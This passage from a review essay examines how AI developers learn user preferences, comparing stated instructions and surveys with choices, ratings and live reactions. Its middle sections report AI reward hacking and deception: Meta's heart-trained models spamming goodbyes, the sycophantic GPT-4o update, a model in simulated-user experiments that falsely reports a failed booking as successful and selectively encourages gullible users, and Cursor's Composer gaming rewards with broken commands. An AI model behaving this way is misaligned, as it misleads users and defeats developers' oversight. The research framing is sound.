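Participants' beliefs are stronger evidence of misjudgement, because averages across many people are less noisy. In April, 41% picked the agent that saw their instructions. On average, they expected it to beat the other agent by 7 percentage points, but it did 4 points worse.

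In the April data, an agent that had both a person's written instructions and their choices predicted 72% of choices, compared with 75% for one that had only the choices. When the instructions and choices pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the instructions 66% of the time, even though the choices were more often right. GPT-5.4 followed the instructions 49% of the time. A developer who adds a box for written instructions to a system that already learns from ratings should check that its predictions don't get worse.

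### How much three points matter

A gap of three percentage points means that an agent shown the choices gets about one more decision right in every 33 than an agent given instructions. The gap looks larger beside the gains over the agent that knew nothing about the person, which were 6 points for the instructions and 9 for the choices.

The AI agent's predictions may not have had much room to improve. In the April data, a standard economic formula fitted to each person's first 13 choices predicted 76% of their new choices, about the same as the agent. The kidney study also found that people don't always choose the same way twice, so no method could predict 100% of choices.

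The design helped the agent that saw the choices, because the new lotteries closely resembled the old ones. Those 13 lottery choices would have been of little use for booking a flight, whereas a written instruction could have covered flights too. The design also helped the agent that received instructions, because participants wrote them straight after choosing, with the choices in front of them. In most surveys and settings pages, people say what they want in general, without any such reminder, so the instructions in this experiment were probably better than usual.

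Lotteries are also unusually easy to describe, since they differ only in prizes and probabilities. The result doesn't carry over directly to AI answers, which differ in many more ways.

### Which emails people want help with

Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026), in *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, studied a task closer to everyday use of AI. Fifty people who regularly handle work email saw pairs of imaginary emails and chose which one in each pair they would rather have an AI draft a reply to. The emails varied in urgency, the effort a reply would take, the sender's importance and whether they were routine. Afterwards, participants ranked these four factors by how much each had mattered to their choices.

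On average, participants ranked urgency first, but it had no detectable overall effect on their choices, while effort had the largest effect. The researchers compared three simple rules for predicting the choices. A rule that weighted the factors by participants' rankings was right 57.7% of the time, one that weighted them equally was right 58.9% of the time, and one that based the weights on the choices was right 61.3% of the time.

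Lai and colleagues overstate this result when they call it a complete inversion of people's preferences. The average ranks for urgency and effort were almost tied, at 2.06 and 2.18, yet the rule based on rankings gave urgency a weight of 40% and effort 30%. The rule based on choices also had an advantage, because its weights came from the same choices it then predicted. Still, people did mistakenly rank urgency about as highly as effort.

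Chen and colleagues discuss a possible explanation for such mistakes. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people have limited access to the causes of their judgements and fill the gap with general theories about what should matter, so their reports are accurate only when those theories are correct. "I need help when I'm short of time" is a sensible theory about email, and Lai and colleagues add that it sounds more professional than admitting to avoiding effort.

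### Taste in writing

Literary taste seems harder to put into words than an attitude to risk. In *LiteraryTaste* (Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025), 60 readers first answered a survey about how much they read, why, and which genres they enjoyed. In the same survey, they rated the importance of twelve qualities, such as rich characters and original style. Each then read 100 pairs of passages and picked the one they preferred from each pair. The passages were about 150 words long and came from old novels, modern fiction, poems, amateur stories and AI-written texts.

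The table shows some of the many ways the researchers tried to predict choices they had held back. Random guessing would be right half the time.

| Information about the reader | How the researchers used it | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Five choices | Shown to an AI model | about 56% |
| Survey answers and demographics | Shown to an AI model | 61% |
| 90 choices | Summarised in a written profile, then shown to an AI model | 61% |
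| 90 choices | Simple statistical model | 62% |
| 90 choices | Small neural network | 71% |
| 90 choices | Language model tuned to the reader | 76% |

Chung and colleagues conclude that a reader's own choices are the best guide if a developer has the resources to tune a model for each person. The tuned models' 76% is probably too high, though, because the researchers tested each model on about ten choices after each of ten rounds of training and kept the best result. A model that guessed at random in every round would average about 74% if judged by its best round. Successive rounds of real training resemble each other, so the inflation should be smaller than it is for random guessing, but it could still be large. The small neural network's 71% is probably too high as well, because the researchers also kept the best of its ten test results.

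The written profile and the simple statistical model didn't have this advantage, and they did no better than the survey, give or take a point. That is not much of a success for the survey, because a prediction of general taste might have done almost as well. An AI model that knew nothing about the readers predicted the majority choice of the three people who had read each pair about 68% of the time. From how often readers agreed, each one was with the majority in roughly 79% of pairs. If the model was equally good whether or not a reader was with the majority, it would match that reader's choice about 60% of the time:

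0.68 × 0.79 + 0.32 × 0.21 ≈ 0.60

The survey's 61% is barely higher. Its questions about the importance of various qualities resemble those in PRISM, which did not improve predictions either.

### Why some tastes are easier to state

People wrote their lottery instructions after choosing, whereas the readers answered the survey before seeing any passages. Chung and colleagues chose this order so that the passages wouldn't influence what readers said about their taste. The readers also ticked boxes instead of writing freely, so some of the survey's weakness may come from its format.

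Preferences about lotteries are easier to state than preferences about prose. Someone who wants to avoid getting nothing can write exactly that, and an agent can check every lottery against it. Prose has no comparable set of standard terms. Two readers may both love "original style", but one means short sentences and the other means strange metaphors. Qualities such as a gripping plot hardly show in 150 words, and what a reader likes in a ghost story may annoy her in a poem. She may not have a settled view until she reads the passage.

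Chung and colleagues suggest that their questions may have missed what mattered, that 60 readers may be too few to learn how survey answers relate to choices, or that the answers may contradict the choices. The data can't distinguish between these explanations. Some answers did match the choices. When the researchers grouped readers by the kinds of passages they chose, all nine readers in a group that leaned towards suspense had said they enjoyed crime, mystery or thrillers.

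A study of film recommendations suggests that a genre label can be quite useful. In *Large Language Models are Competitive Near Cold-start Recommenders*, Sanner, Balog and colleagues (2023) asked 153 people to write a short description of the films they liked and then name five favourites. Each person later rated 40 films. An AI model used the descriptions to rank the films each person hadn't seen, and the researchers scored the rankings on a scale where 1 is perfect.

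| Basis of the ranking | Score |
|---|---|
| Random order | 0.51 |
| Popularity | 0.53 |
| Written description | 0.57 |
| Favourite films, best conventional method | 0.58 |

The difference between the last two is well within the margin of error. The typical person took about a minute to write the description and nearly three to name five films, so for a new user the description was the quicker way to get the same result. Many people wrote something like "I like comedies", and an AI model can already identify comedies.

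However, five favourites are very little evidence of someone's taste, and Sanner and colleagues studied only new users. A service with years of a person's ratings might predict their taste much better from those ratings than from a paragraph describing it.

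## Reactions from users of live chatbots: Meta and OpenAI

Researchers paid the PRISM participants to rate answers. Users of a live chatbot react only when they choose to, but they ask about their own problems and are affected by the answers. A company with millions of such users can train on their behaviour instead of surveying them. Meta and OpenAI have both tried this and published accounts of what went wrong.

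### Hearts on Meta AI

Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold an answer to add a heart emoji, which Meta calls a Love reaction. They do this for about 0.1% of messages. Han and colleagues chose to train on hearts because Meta had enough of them, their meaning was clear, and new users who gave more hearts were more likely to keep using the chatbot.

To check this last point, they recorded how users reacted on their first day and whether those users were still active 8 to 14 days later. The analysis accounted for other differences between users, such as how many messages they sent on the first day.

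| Reaction on the first day | Odds ratio for returning, per extra 10 percentage points |
|---|---|
| Heart | 1.08 |
| Thumbs up | 1.05 |
| Thumbs down | 0.93 |

The odds of returning are the chance that a user returns divided by the chance that they don't. If 30% of users normally return, an odds ratio of 1.08 corresponds to 31.6% returning. If the percentages are shares of messages, this small difference goes with ten extra hearts per hundred messages, a large increase when the average is one per thousand. People who already liked the chatbot probably gave more hearts and came back more, so the result doesn't show that training a model to get more hearts would keep more users.

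Han and colleagues trained a reward model on a million answers, 100,000 of which had received a heart. At one heart per thousand messages, it takes about 100 million messages to collect 100,000 hearts. A developer with 10,000 users who each send ten messages a week would need 19 years to collect them.

Most reward models learn from pairs of answers to the same prompt, but a heart reaction applies to a single answer. To test how much this matters, Han and colleagues took a public dataset of comparisons and kept only one answer from each pair and whether it had won. A reward model trained on this data was only about 3% less accurate at picking the better of two answers. However, raters had judged every answer in that dataset, whereas users usually haven't judged an answer that has no heart.

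### Predicting hearts

The reward model predicted very well which version of Meta's chatbot would get more hearts. It scored ten versions' answers to the same 10,000 prompts, and the researchers compared each version's average score with the change in its rate of hearts in live tests. The correlation was 0.95. With only ten versions, the true correlation could plausibly be as low as 0.80, which is still well above the 0.47 between survey answers and shares of headlines. Prediction was easier with the reward model than with the survey, because the model was trained on past hearts and was predicting future ones.

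It would be much less useful for predicting a single reaction. It scored an answer with a heart higher than one without about 85% of the time. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, a cut-off that includes half of the answers with hearts would also include about 7% of those without. Only one in every 1,000 answers has a heart, so fewer than 1% of the answers above the cut-off would have one.

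### What training for hearts changed

Han and colleagues next trained three versions of a chat model, all using reward models for helpfulness and safety that were based on trained annotators' judgements. For the "moderate" and "aggressive" versions, they also used the heart model, with weights of 0.1 and 0.3 respectively, compared with 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety. They then randomly assigned users of the live chatbot to the three versions, each of which answered at least a million prompts.

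| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the rate of hearts | | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe answers in a safety test | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

A rise of 28% means about 1,280 hearts per million messages instead of 1,000. The moderate version's 9.7% gain was only just significant (p = 0.034), and the calculation treated every message as independent. One enthusiastic user can give many hearts, so the true uncertainty is larger, and the gain might be due to chance. A small developer would struggle to run such a test, because with 100,000 messages a week it would take 20 weeks to collect a million for each of two versions.

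The paper reports helpfulness losses of 4% and 16%, but percentages of a reward don't mean much, because the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the differences between rewards. The aggressive version's average reward was 0.25 lower than the baseline's. For a typical pair of answers, the formula therefore predicts that an annotator would prefer the baseline's answer to the aggressive version's about 56% of the time, and to the moderate version's about 52% of the time.

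The most visible side effect was that the models learned to say goodbye. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have a heart reaction, since people often gave one as they left. One tuned model responded to a greeting with "It was nice chatting with you." The aggressive version sometimes said goodbye in every turn when a user typed gibberish. Han and colleagues quote "Bye! Sending Love!" as typical. Both tuned versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the reward's designers didn't intend.

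The answers hardly changed in length, but they became more cheerful. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. The heart model was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, and it sometimes marked down justified refusals. Hearts seem to measure warmth more than accuracy, so a developer whose users say they want accuracy could train on hearts and get a friendlier assistant that is no more accurate.

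### Four faults in user signals

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how a different team at Meta improved the model behind the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, over 15 versions. The team trained models to predict several user signals, including whether someone pressed thumbs up and whether they continued the conversation within ten minutes. The team's main reward model had instead learned from annotators' preferences. In a small study, the predictions for these two signals largely agreed with the reward model about which versions were better. Even so, the team concluded that models predicting user signals were unsuitable for training the chat model directly.

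One reason is delayed feedback. Suppose a user asks for help planning a holiday and the assistant asks about her budget. She answers the question without rating it, then gives the finished itinerary a thumbs-up. Her feedback doesn't record that the question improved the itinerary, so a model trained on such data will favour long answers over clarifying questions.

People also tend to press thumbs up at the end of a conversation, when pleasantries and flattery are common. This habit led to the goodbyes in the heart experiment.

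The share of reactions that are positive also varies between uses, such as romantic role-play and image generation. Suppose role-play gets 900 positive reactions and 100 negative ones, while image generation gets 300 positive and 700 negative. A model could predict 80% of these reactions correctly just by identifying the use, without assessing the quality of the answers. It would be useless for choosing between two answers to the same message, because it would predict the same reaction to both.

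Finally, the models relied too heavily on earlier turns. A user who has just called the assistant wonderful is likely to react well to whatever comes next, so a model can learn to base its score on the compliment instead of the answer.

Comparing answers to the same message avoids the last two faults, because both answers share the same use and earlier turns. Chen and colleagues compared PRISM answers only within a conversation for a similar reason. In a live chatbot, most messages get only one answer, so a developer who wants comparisons has to show some users two.

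Nie and colleagues also cite the failure of their twelfth version. On conversations from real users, their reward model scored that version's answers above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, a higher rate than any successful version achieved. But in the live test, activity per active user fell by 2.9%. This failure is weaker evidence against user signals than the four faults are, because the reward model was trained on annotators' judgements. It shows that training too hard on any reward model can backfire.

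The team still makes limited use of predictions of whether users will give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation. The chat model writes several answers to a message, reward models rank them, and the best become examples for the next round of training. The predictions contribute to the ranking, but annotators' preferences remain the main source of reward. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch raised engagement in live tests. The judgements of annotators, who weren't the users, were therefore good enough to increase engagement, although more engagement doesn't necessarily mean that users were better off.

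### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, OpenAI blamed the sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback. According to its longer account of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes, including changes to memory, the freshness of the data and the use of feedback. Each had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions.

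OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that thumbs data probably increased the sycophancy further because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. It called this an early assessment. It did not publish a test of the update without the thumbs reward, so nobody outside the company can say how much of the sycophancy came from thumbs data. But the explanation is plausible, since training on ratings also made models more sycophantic in PRISM-X.

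Before the release, OpenAI had tested the model in several ways:

- Automated tests of abilities and behaviour generally looked good.
- A small group of users tried the model in a live test and seemed to like it.
- Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off.
- No test required for release measured sycophancy.

The company followed the users' reactions rather than the testers' impressions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

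The Decoder, a technology news site, summarised a *New York Times* investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025) by Hill and Valentino-DeVries. By that account, the version won its live tests because people returned to it more often, while the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone warned that it was too sycophantic. OpenAI says that testers discussed tone and style but did not explicitly flag sycophancy. The two accounts differ on how specific the warning was, but in both, favourable user data outweighed it.

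The live test could hardly have caught the problem, because OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions, and it had just trained the model on those reactions. If users reward flattery, a more flattering model will do well in both training and the test.

OpenAI noticed the problem within two days of the full release. Late on Sunday 27 April it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It promised to add tests for sycophancy, to let poor behaviour block a release even when user data look good, and to give more weight to hands-on testing. It also planned to let volunteers try some models before release.

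OpenAI also promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That is hard to do, because Han and colleagues found that distant outcomes, such as whether users return, are much harder to predict from particular answers than hearts are. If the newspaper's account is right, people returned more often to the sycophantic version, so weighting long-term satisfaction might not have helped either.

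### Harms that users don't notice

A thumbs-up can only reflect what the user knows when giving it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, showed this by training a small language model on reactions from simulated users. In one scenario, a user asked the assistant to book a ticket, and the booking tool failed without the user seeing it. Users tended to react badly when the assistant admitted the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded.

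In another scenario, users talked about temptations such as drugs or theft. Only 2% of them rewarded encouragement to give in, but the model learned to encourage those users and give everyone else proper advice. This would be very hard to spot in an average across all users. However, the experiment made the 2% easy for the model to identify, because the text about them hinted that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and real users might give fewer clues.

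Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for similar problems in real reactions to Claude, Anthropic's assistant. They used an AI model to classify more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down, looking for conversations that could lead people to form false beliefs, make moral judgements that weren't really theirs, or act in ways that didn't fit their values. For example, Claude sometimes confirmed a user's theory that others were persecuting her, or wrote every message that someone sent to a partner.

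Conversations in which this risk was moderate or severe had a higher share of thumbs-up than average, for all three kinds of harm. But the share was well below average when there were signs that users had actually acted on the assistant's words in ways that didn't fit their values, which they often said they regretted. It was above average when there were signs that users had come to believe something false, presumably because they didn't know it was false.

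The researchers couldn't observe how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. People who seek validation might give a thumbs-up to almost anything. But the pattern was similar across subjects, so more generous ratings in, for instance, conversations about relationships don't fully explain it.

Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, generated 32 answers to each, and had the reward model choose among them. It chose harmful answers about as often as random selection would, so it neither favoured them, as users seemed to, nor selected against them.

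Reactions can also change over time when users' opinions don't. The share of risky conversations in the Claude data rose between late 2024 and late 2025, possibly because newer models make fewer basic mistakes. If fewer people press thumbs down over broken code, emotional conversations will make up a larger share of the reactions even if they are no more common. A developer comparing reactions across years could mistake such a shift for a change in what users want.

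### When users do nothing

Users gave only one heart per thousand messages. Han and colleagues labelled every answer without a heart as a negative example, although many users must have liked an answer without reacting to it. Some kinds of answer also draw more reactions than others, which distorts the data, as it does with reviews.

In *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) propose a way to deal with both problems. Their running example is a button that copies an answer. They assume that a user copies an answer only if she likes it and is also inclined to copy in that situation.

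| | Inclined to copy | Not inclined to copy |
|---|---|---|
| Likes the answer | Copies it | Does nothing |
| Dislikes the answer | Does nothing | Does nothing |

Let p be the chance that she likes the answer and t the chance that she is inclined to copy. Then the chance of a copy is p × t, and if she doesn't copy, the chance that she liked the answer anyway is

P(liked, given no copy) = p(1 - t) / (1 - pt)

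Suppose p is 0.6. After a factual question, people might often copy a good answer, so t could be 0.9. If the user copies nothing, the chance that she liked the answer falls from 60% to 13%. In casual chat, t might be 0.2, and the chance falls only to 55%. Counting a failure to copy as dislike would therefore be roughly right for factual questions but badly wrong for casual chat.

The method starts with rough estimates of p and t for every answer. It uses them to work out how likely each silent user is to be in each of the three silent groups, adjusts the estimates to fit, and repeats. The final estimate of p is the reward.

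Wang and colleagues tested this on three datasets of explicit ratings by hiding most of the ratings and simulating who would react. The table shows how much of the variance in the true ratings each method explained.

| Dataset | Silence counted as dislike | Best existing method | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 12% | 28% | 31% |
| UltraFeedback | 15% | 48% | 52% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 55% | 75% | 79% |

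Most of the improvement comes from not treating silence as dislike, and several older methods don't treat it that way either. The new method adds three or four points.

The proof that the method's rewards are unbiased assumes that the estimated chances of belonging to each group are correct, which reactions alone can't guarantee. If people copy 12% of a certain kind of answer, p could be 0.6 and t 0.2, or p could be 0.2 and t 0.6, because the formula for copying gives 12% either way. A developer could find out which is right by asking a small random sample of users for deliberate ratings, as the study of Yahoo! listeners did with songs.

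The simulations also assumed that users react far more often than Meta's users do. Wang and colleagues varied from 10% to 90% the share of liked answers that drew a reaction. If Meta's users like half of all answers, only one liked answer in 500 gets a heart. A missing heart then lowers the chance that the user liked the answer only from 50% to 49.95%. The method might work better for copying, which people do for their own benefit. But they may also copy a bad answer to complain about it, and the method would count that as approval.

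### Code that users keep

Users' behaviour is more informative in programming, because they have to work with the code they accept. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, trains its Composer model on what its users do. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company collects reactions to the current version, adjusts the model, checks it on standard tests and releases the result, as often as every five hours. In a live comparison, the new version's edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the user's code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.

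Jackson and colleagues prefer real users to simulated ones because a person is much harder to simulate than a computer. PRISM-X supports this view, since its simulated users were a poor substitute for real ones. Jackson and colleagues also expect real users to expose reward hacking, because people with work to finish will notice if the model only appears to help.

Composer still learned to exploit loopholes. At first, Cursor discarded any example in which the model gave an invalid command to a tool, so the model learned to avoid low scores by giving broken commands on tasks where it was likely to fail. Later, it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it got no penalty for code it hadn't written. Meta's thumbs-up data, by contrast, discouraged clarifying questions. Neither reward accounted for how many questions a model should ask, which depends on how ambiguous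 the request is.

Cursor fixed the first problem by counting broken commands as bad examples instead of discarding them. It caught the second by monitoring how often the model edited code, and then changed the reward. Jackson and colleagues argue that a higher reward means a better model if the reward captures what users want. The reward comes closer to doing that for code that has to run than for emotional advice. Even with code, though, a user may keep a security flaw she hasn't noticed.

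### What a live test can catch

Training on live reactions can fail in two ways. First, the reward model may mispredict how users will react, which a live test will reveal. Meta's twelfth character model, for example, scored well and then lost engagement. Second, the reward model may predict reactions correctly, but those reactions may be a poor guide to quality. Meta's aggressive version received more hearts, and users in OpenAI's live test seemed to like the sycophantic model. A live test that counts the same reactions will record this second kind of failure as a success.

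Live feedback is still worth collecting because it comes from people with real tasks. Paid annotators may not share those people's goals, and researchers can't write survey questions about faults that nobody has thought of. OpenAI says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so a developer with only a few reactions could start by reading the conversations that got one. This doesn't require a reward model, which the assistant could learn to exploit.

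If she has enough reactions to train on, the safest approach on this evidence is the one Meta's character team settled on. They used reactions to help rank answers and took most of the reward from deliberate judgements. She should also judge each new version by a measure she hasn't trained on. Experts could check a random sample of answers for errors and flattery, and she could ask some users a week later whether the advice they followed turned out well.

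## Using stated answers on purpose: public votes on AI principles and a test of a social media feed

Asking users a week later how the assistant's advice turned out gives their considered opinion more weight than their first reaction. Some researchers go further and use stated answers to decide how a system should behave, even when those answers conflict with what people click on or rate highly.

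### Why a stated answer might deserve priority

The main argument for using stated answers is that people often choose without thinking. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) discusses a theory that biases have the most influence when people think fast. If so, an algorithm that learns from impulsive behaviour, such as lingering on a post, will copy those biases. Suppose someone scrolls through furious posts until one in the morning, regrets it the next day and decides she wants fewer of them. Her scrolling accurately shows what holds her attention, but her later decision is better evidence of what she wants.

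Surveys can also reach people who never click a feedback button. A developer can invite a random sample of all her users, and even people who don't use AI but are affected by it. Some will decline, but she knows whom she invited.

When people vote on a principle, they can also consider what an assistant should do for everyone, while a user who presses thumbs up usually judges only whether an answer suited her. Users seemed to like the sycophantic update to GPT-4o, but few people would vote for a rule that an assistant should flatter them.

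But the argument from reflection applies only to answers people have thought about, and someone can tick a survey box as automatically as she clicks on a post. She may also enjoy celebrity gossip but say she doesn't want it because she is embarrassed. A developer could show her both her answer and her viewing history, and ask which one the feed should follow. If she sticks to her answer after seeing the conflict, there is a good case for following it.

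### A constitution written from public votes

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation in San Francisco, trained a model on principles that members of the public had voted for. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, describe the steps:

1. The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults, representative by age, gender, income and region. They left out people who knew nothing about generative AI.
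2. Participants voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on statements about how a chatbot should behave, and could add their own after 30 votes. They cast 38,252 votes and submitted 1,127 statements.
3. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and requests that training couldn't meet, such as reporting crimes. This left 275 statements.
4. They kept the statements with the broadest support until they had 95 distinct ideas, as many as in the constitution Anthropic already used.
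5. They merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".
6. A model wrote pairs of responses, and an AI model chose the one that better fitted a principle. These choices served as preference data.

To measure support in the fourth step, the researchers sorted participants into two groups with similar voting patterns and multiplied the groups' levels of agreement:

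consensus = share agreeing in group A × share agreeing in group B

Suppose group A has twice as many members as group B. A statement with 95% support in A and 45% in B gets 78% of all votes, but its consensus score is 0.43. A statement with 75% support in both groups scores 0.56, so it ranks higher despite getting fewer votes.

This partly answers an objection in *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), that a collective constitution is a kind of majority rule that binds users who disagreed with it. The lowest score in the constitution was about 0.72, so every principle had the support of at least about 72% of each group. The larger group couldn't outvote the smaller one, but a minority of 5% spread across both groups could still be outvoted.

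### How the public's model compared

The researchers trained a second model in the same way on Anthropic's existing constitution. The two constitutions shared about half of their ideas. The public's version put more emphasis on impartiality and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and it more often described what an AI should do than what it should avoid.

Paid workers from a data-labelling company, not the people who had voted, rated the models' answers. They talked to two models at once and chose the better response, making 500 comparisons for each pair of models. The researchers converted the results into Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players.

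| | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Language understanding test | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics test | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness (Elo) | 6 | 8 |
| Harmlessness (Elo) | 0 | 22 |

A lead of 22 Elo points means winning about 53% of comparisons. That lead was only just statistically significant, and the difference in helpfulness was not significant. On a test of social stereotypes, the public's model showed less bias in all nine categories, including disability.

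Both models also learned from the same human judgements of helpfulness, which helps explain why they were so similar. The experiment compared two sets of principles, so it can't show whether training on principles works better than training on ratings.

It is also unclear how closely the model followed the public's principles. Huang and colleagues did not measure this directly, and *C3AI* (2025) notes that researchers had still not investigated how far such a model follows a specific principle. Some examples were encouraging. When Huang's team asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained the evidence that it was real, while the other model refused to answer. This fits the public's wish for objectivity, but the team had chosen prompts they expected to bring out differences.

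The 2023 models are long out of date, and the method seems to have had few direct successors. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) found no other attempt to make Constitutional AI more participatory, and they note that this one covered only Americans. The next large exercise came from OpenAI, which asked people in many countries about particular responses.

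### OpenAI's public-input study

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a study of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. All of them could read English, and roughly a third were in the United States.

Participants didn't read the Spec. Each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people might reasonably disagree about the best response, ranked four responses to each prompt, and explained their ranking. This is much closer to rating AI answers than to voting on principles, although the prompts were synthetic and participants weren't seeking answers for themselves.

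OpenAI then had GPT-5 Thinking rank the same responses according to the Spec. Participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. If that figure counts pairs of responses, random guessing would agree about 50% of the time. But the model had already learned from data on human preferences, so some of the agreement may come from that training rather than the content of the Spec.

Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. To turn them into proposed changes, OpenAI used two methods:

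- An AI model looked for patterns in the disagreements, drafted new wording, and tested whether rankings based on that wording matched participants' rankings better.
- A researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and an AI model checked whether participants' written explanations supported them.

The researcher noticed things that the automated method missed, such as the value participants would place on recognising indirect signs of suicidal intent. Nobody asked participants whether they agreed with the final proposals.

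The revised Spec that OpenAI (2025) published in October allows the assistant to write political content for a broad audience on any topic or politician. It also allows the assistant to criticise pseudo-scientific practices, with conversion therapy as an example. The assistant still may not write political messages aimed at a particular person or demographic group, and the restrictions on erotica remain. OpenAI's *Political campaigning restrictions* also prohibit campaigns from distributing messages tailored to segments of voters, even if a person reviews each message first.

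*Decentralising LLM Alignment* (2025) criticises projects that collect public input without giving participants power over the final model. The criticism applies to OpenAI's study, because the company decided which disagreements should change the Spec. OpenAI had a reason to keep that power, since ranking four versions of one persuasive letter doesn't prompt anyone to consider what happens when a campaign sends a million of them. However, a company could use the same reasoning to set aside any result it dislikes, so it helps that OpenAI published the data. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* lists collective alignment among the kinds of public feedback the company is still investing in.

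### What Twitter users said they wanted to see

Neither project compared stated answers with what the same people did. Milli and colleagues came closer in a February 2023 study of 806 American Twitter users. A browser extension collected the first ten posts that Twitter's algorithm had chosen for each person, largely by predicting what that person would engage with. The researchers also collected the ten most recent posts from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw all the posts in random order and said whether they wanted to see posts like each one.

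The table shows how the algorithm's choices differed from the chronological feed, in standard deviations.

| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in posts | +0.47 |
| Partisanship of political posts | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of the other side after reading | -0.17 |
| Wanting to see such posts, all subjects | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such posts, politics only | -0.18 |

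Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spend more time on the site when the algorithm chooses the posts. Participants' stated preferences also favoured the algorithm, but only slightly. For political posts, their stated preferences conflicted with behaviour, because they wanted these posts less when the algorithm had picked them.

Milli and colleagues next built a third feed for each person from the ten posts, out of about twenty, that the person most wanted to see. These posts were happier than the algorithm's choices and less angry, sad, anxious, partisan and hostile.

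Most of the improvement in partisanship and hostility came from removing posts by people on the other political side, so ranking by stated preference could leave people hearing mostly from those who agree with them. Readers saw less abuse of their own side but about as much abuse of their opponents. Their feelings about the two sides after reading didn't differ significantly from those produced by the algorithm's choices.

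A small change reduced this problem. Participants could answer only yes, no or indifferent, so many posts had tied scores. When the researchers broke ties in favour of posts without hostility towards the other side, instead of at random, the feed became much less hostile without showing people more posts from their own side. A developer can therefore follow stated preferences and still add a goal that no individual user asked for.

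Nobody used the third feed, so the study can't show whether people would have stayed on Twitter or been more satisfied after a month. The feed's posts also came from a pool of only about twenty per person, half of which the algorithm had selected. Participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general.

Milli and colleagues call the participants' answers stated preferences, but each answer was a judgement of a post the person had just read. For an AI developer, the closest equivalent to these answers is a deliberate rating of a response, and the equivalent of engagement is whether the user keeps chatting. The study therefore supports giving deliberate judgements more weight than behavioural signals, but it doesn't show that general statements about what people value should override their ratings.

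### One word, several meanings

General statements can hide disagreement. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analysed what the 1,500 PRISM participants wrote when asked how an AI model should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and no other value exceeded 23%.

Most people who asked for truthfulness only used words such as "factual" or "accurate". Those who explained themselves meant different things. Some wanted to hear all sides and decide for themselves, some wanted reliable sources or expert consensus, and others wanted facts that are unpopular or politically incorrect. An assistant that gives only the expert consensus on a disputed subject will satisfy the second group but may annoy the other two.

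Other requests directly contradicted each other. Of the 229 participants who mentioned whether an AI should seem human, 57% wanted it to and 33% did not. Of the 162 who mentioned restrictions on what an AI may say, 65% wanted them and 23% objected, sometimes calling them censorship.

These percentages depend on how the researchers interpreted short texts. Two people who independently coded a sample agreed only moderately, with a score of 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The half of participants outside the 49% may still have cared about truth, because participants wrote about 40 words each on whatever came to mind and had rated factual answers as very important on the survey's sliders.

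Ratings don't resolve conflicting definitions. If two people each pick the answer they consider more "truthful" and choose differently, a standard reward model averages their choices, and the developer may never learn why they disagreed. Their written answers at least show the developer that they disagree. People can also write down conditions that they can't express by choosing between two answers. One participant wanted an AI never to sound human unless the user asked it to, which a developer could turn into a setting.

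### Answers that sound respectable

People may also vote for principles because they sound good. In the vote that Huang and colleagues organised, the gap between the shares who agreed and disagreed was about 75 percentage points for the median statement. That could show real consensus, but people give up nothing by agreeing that AI should be respectful. In PRISM, abstract priorities like this barely predicted which answers people rated highly.

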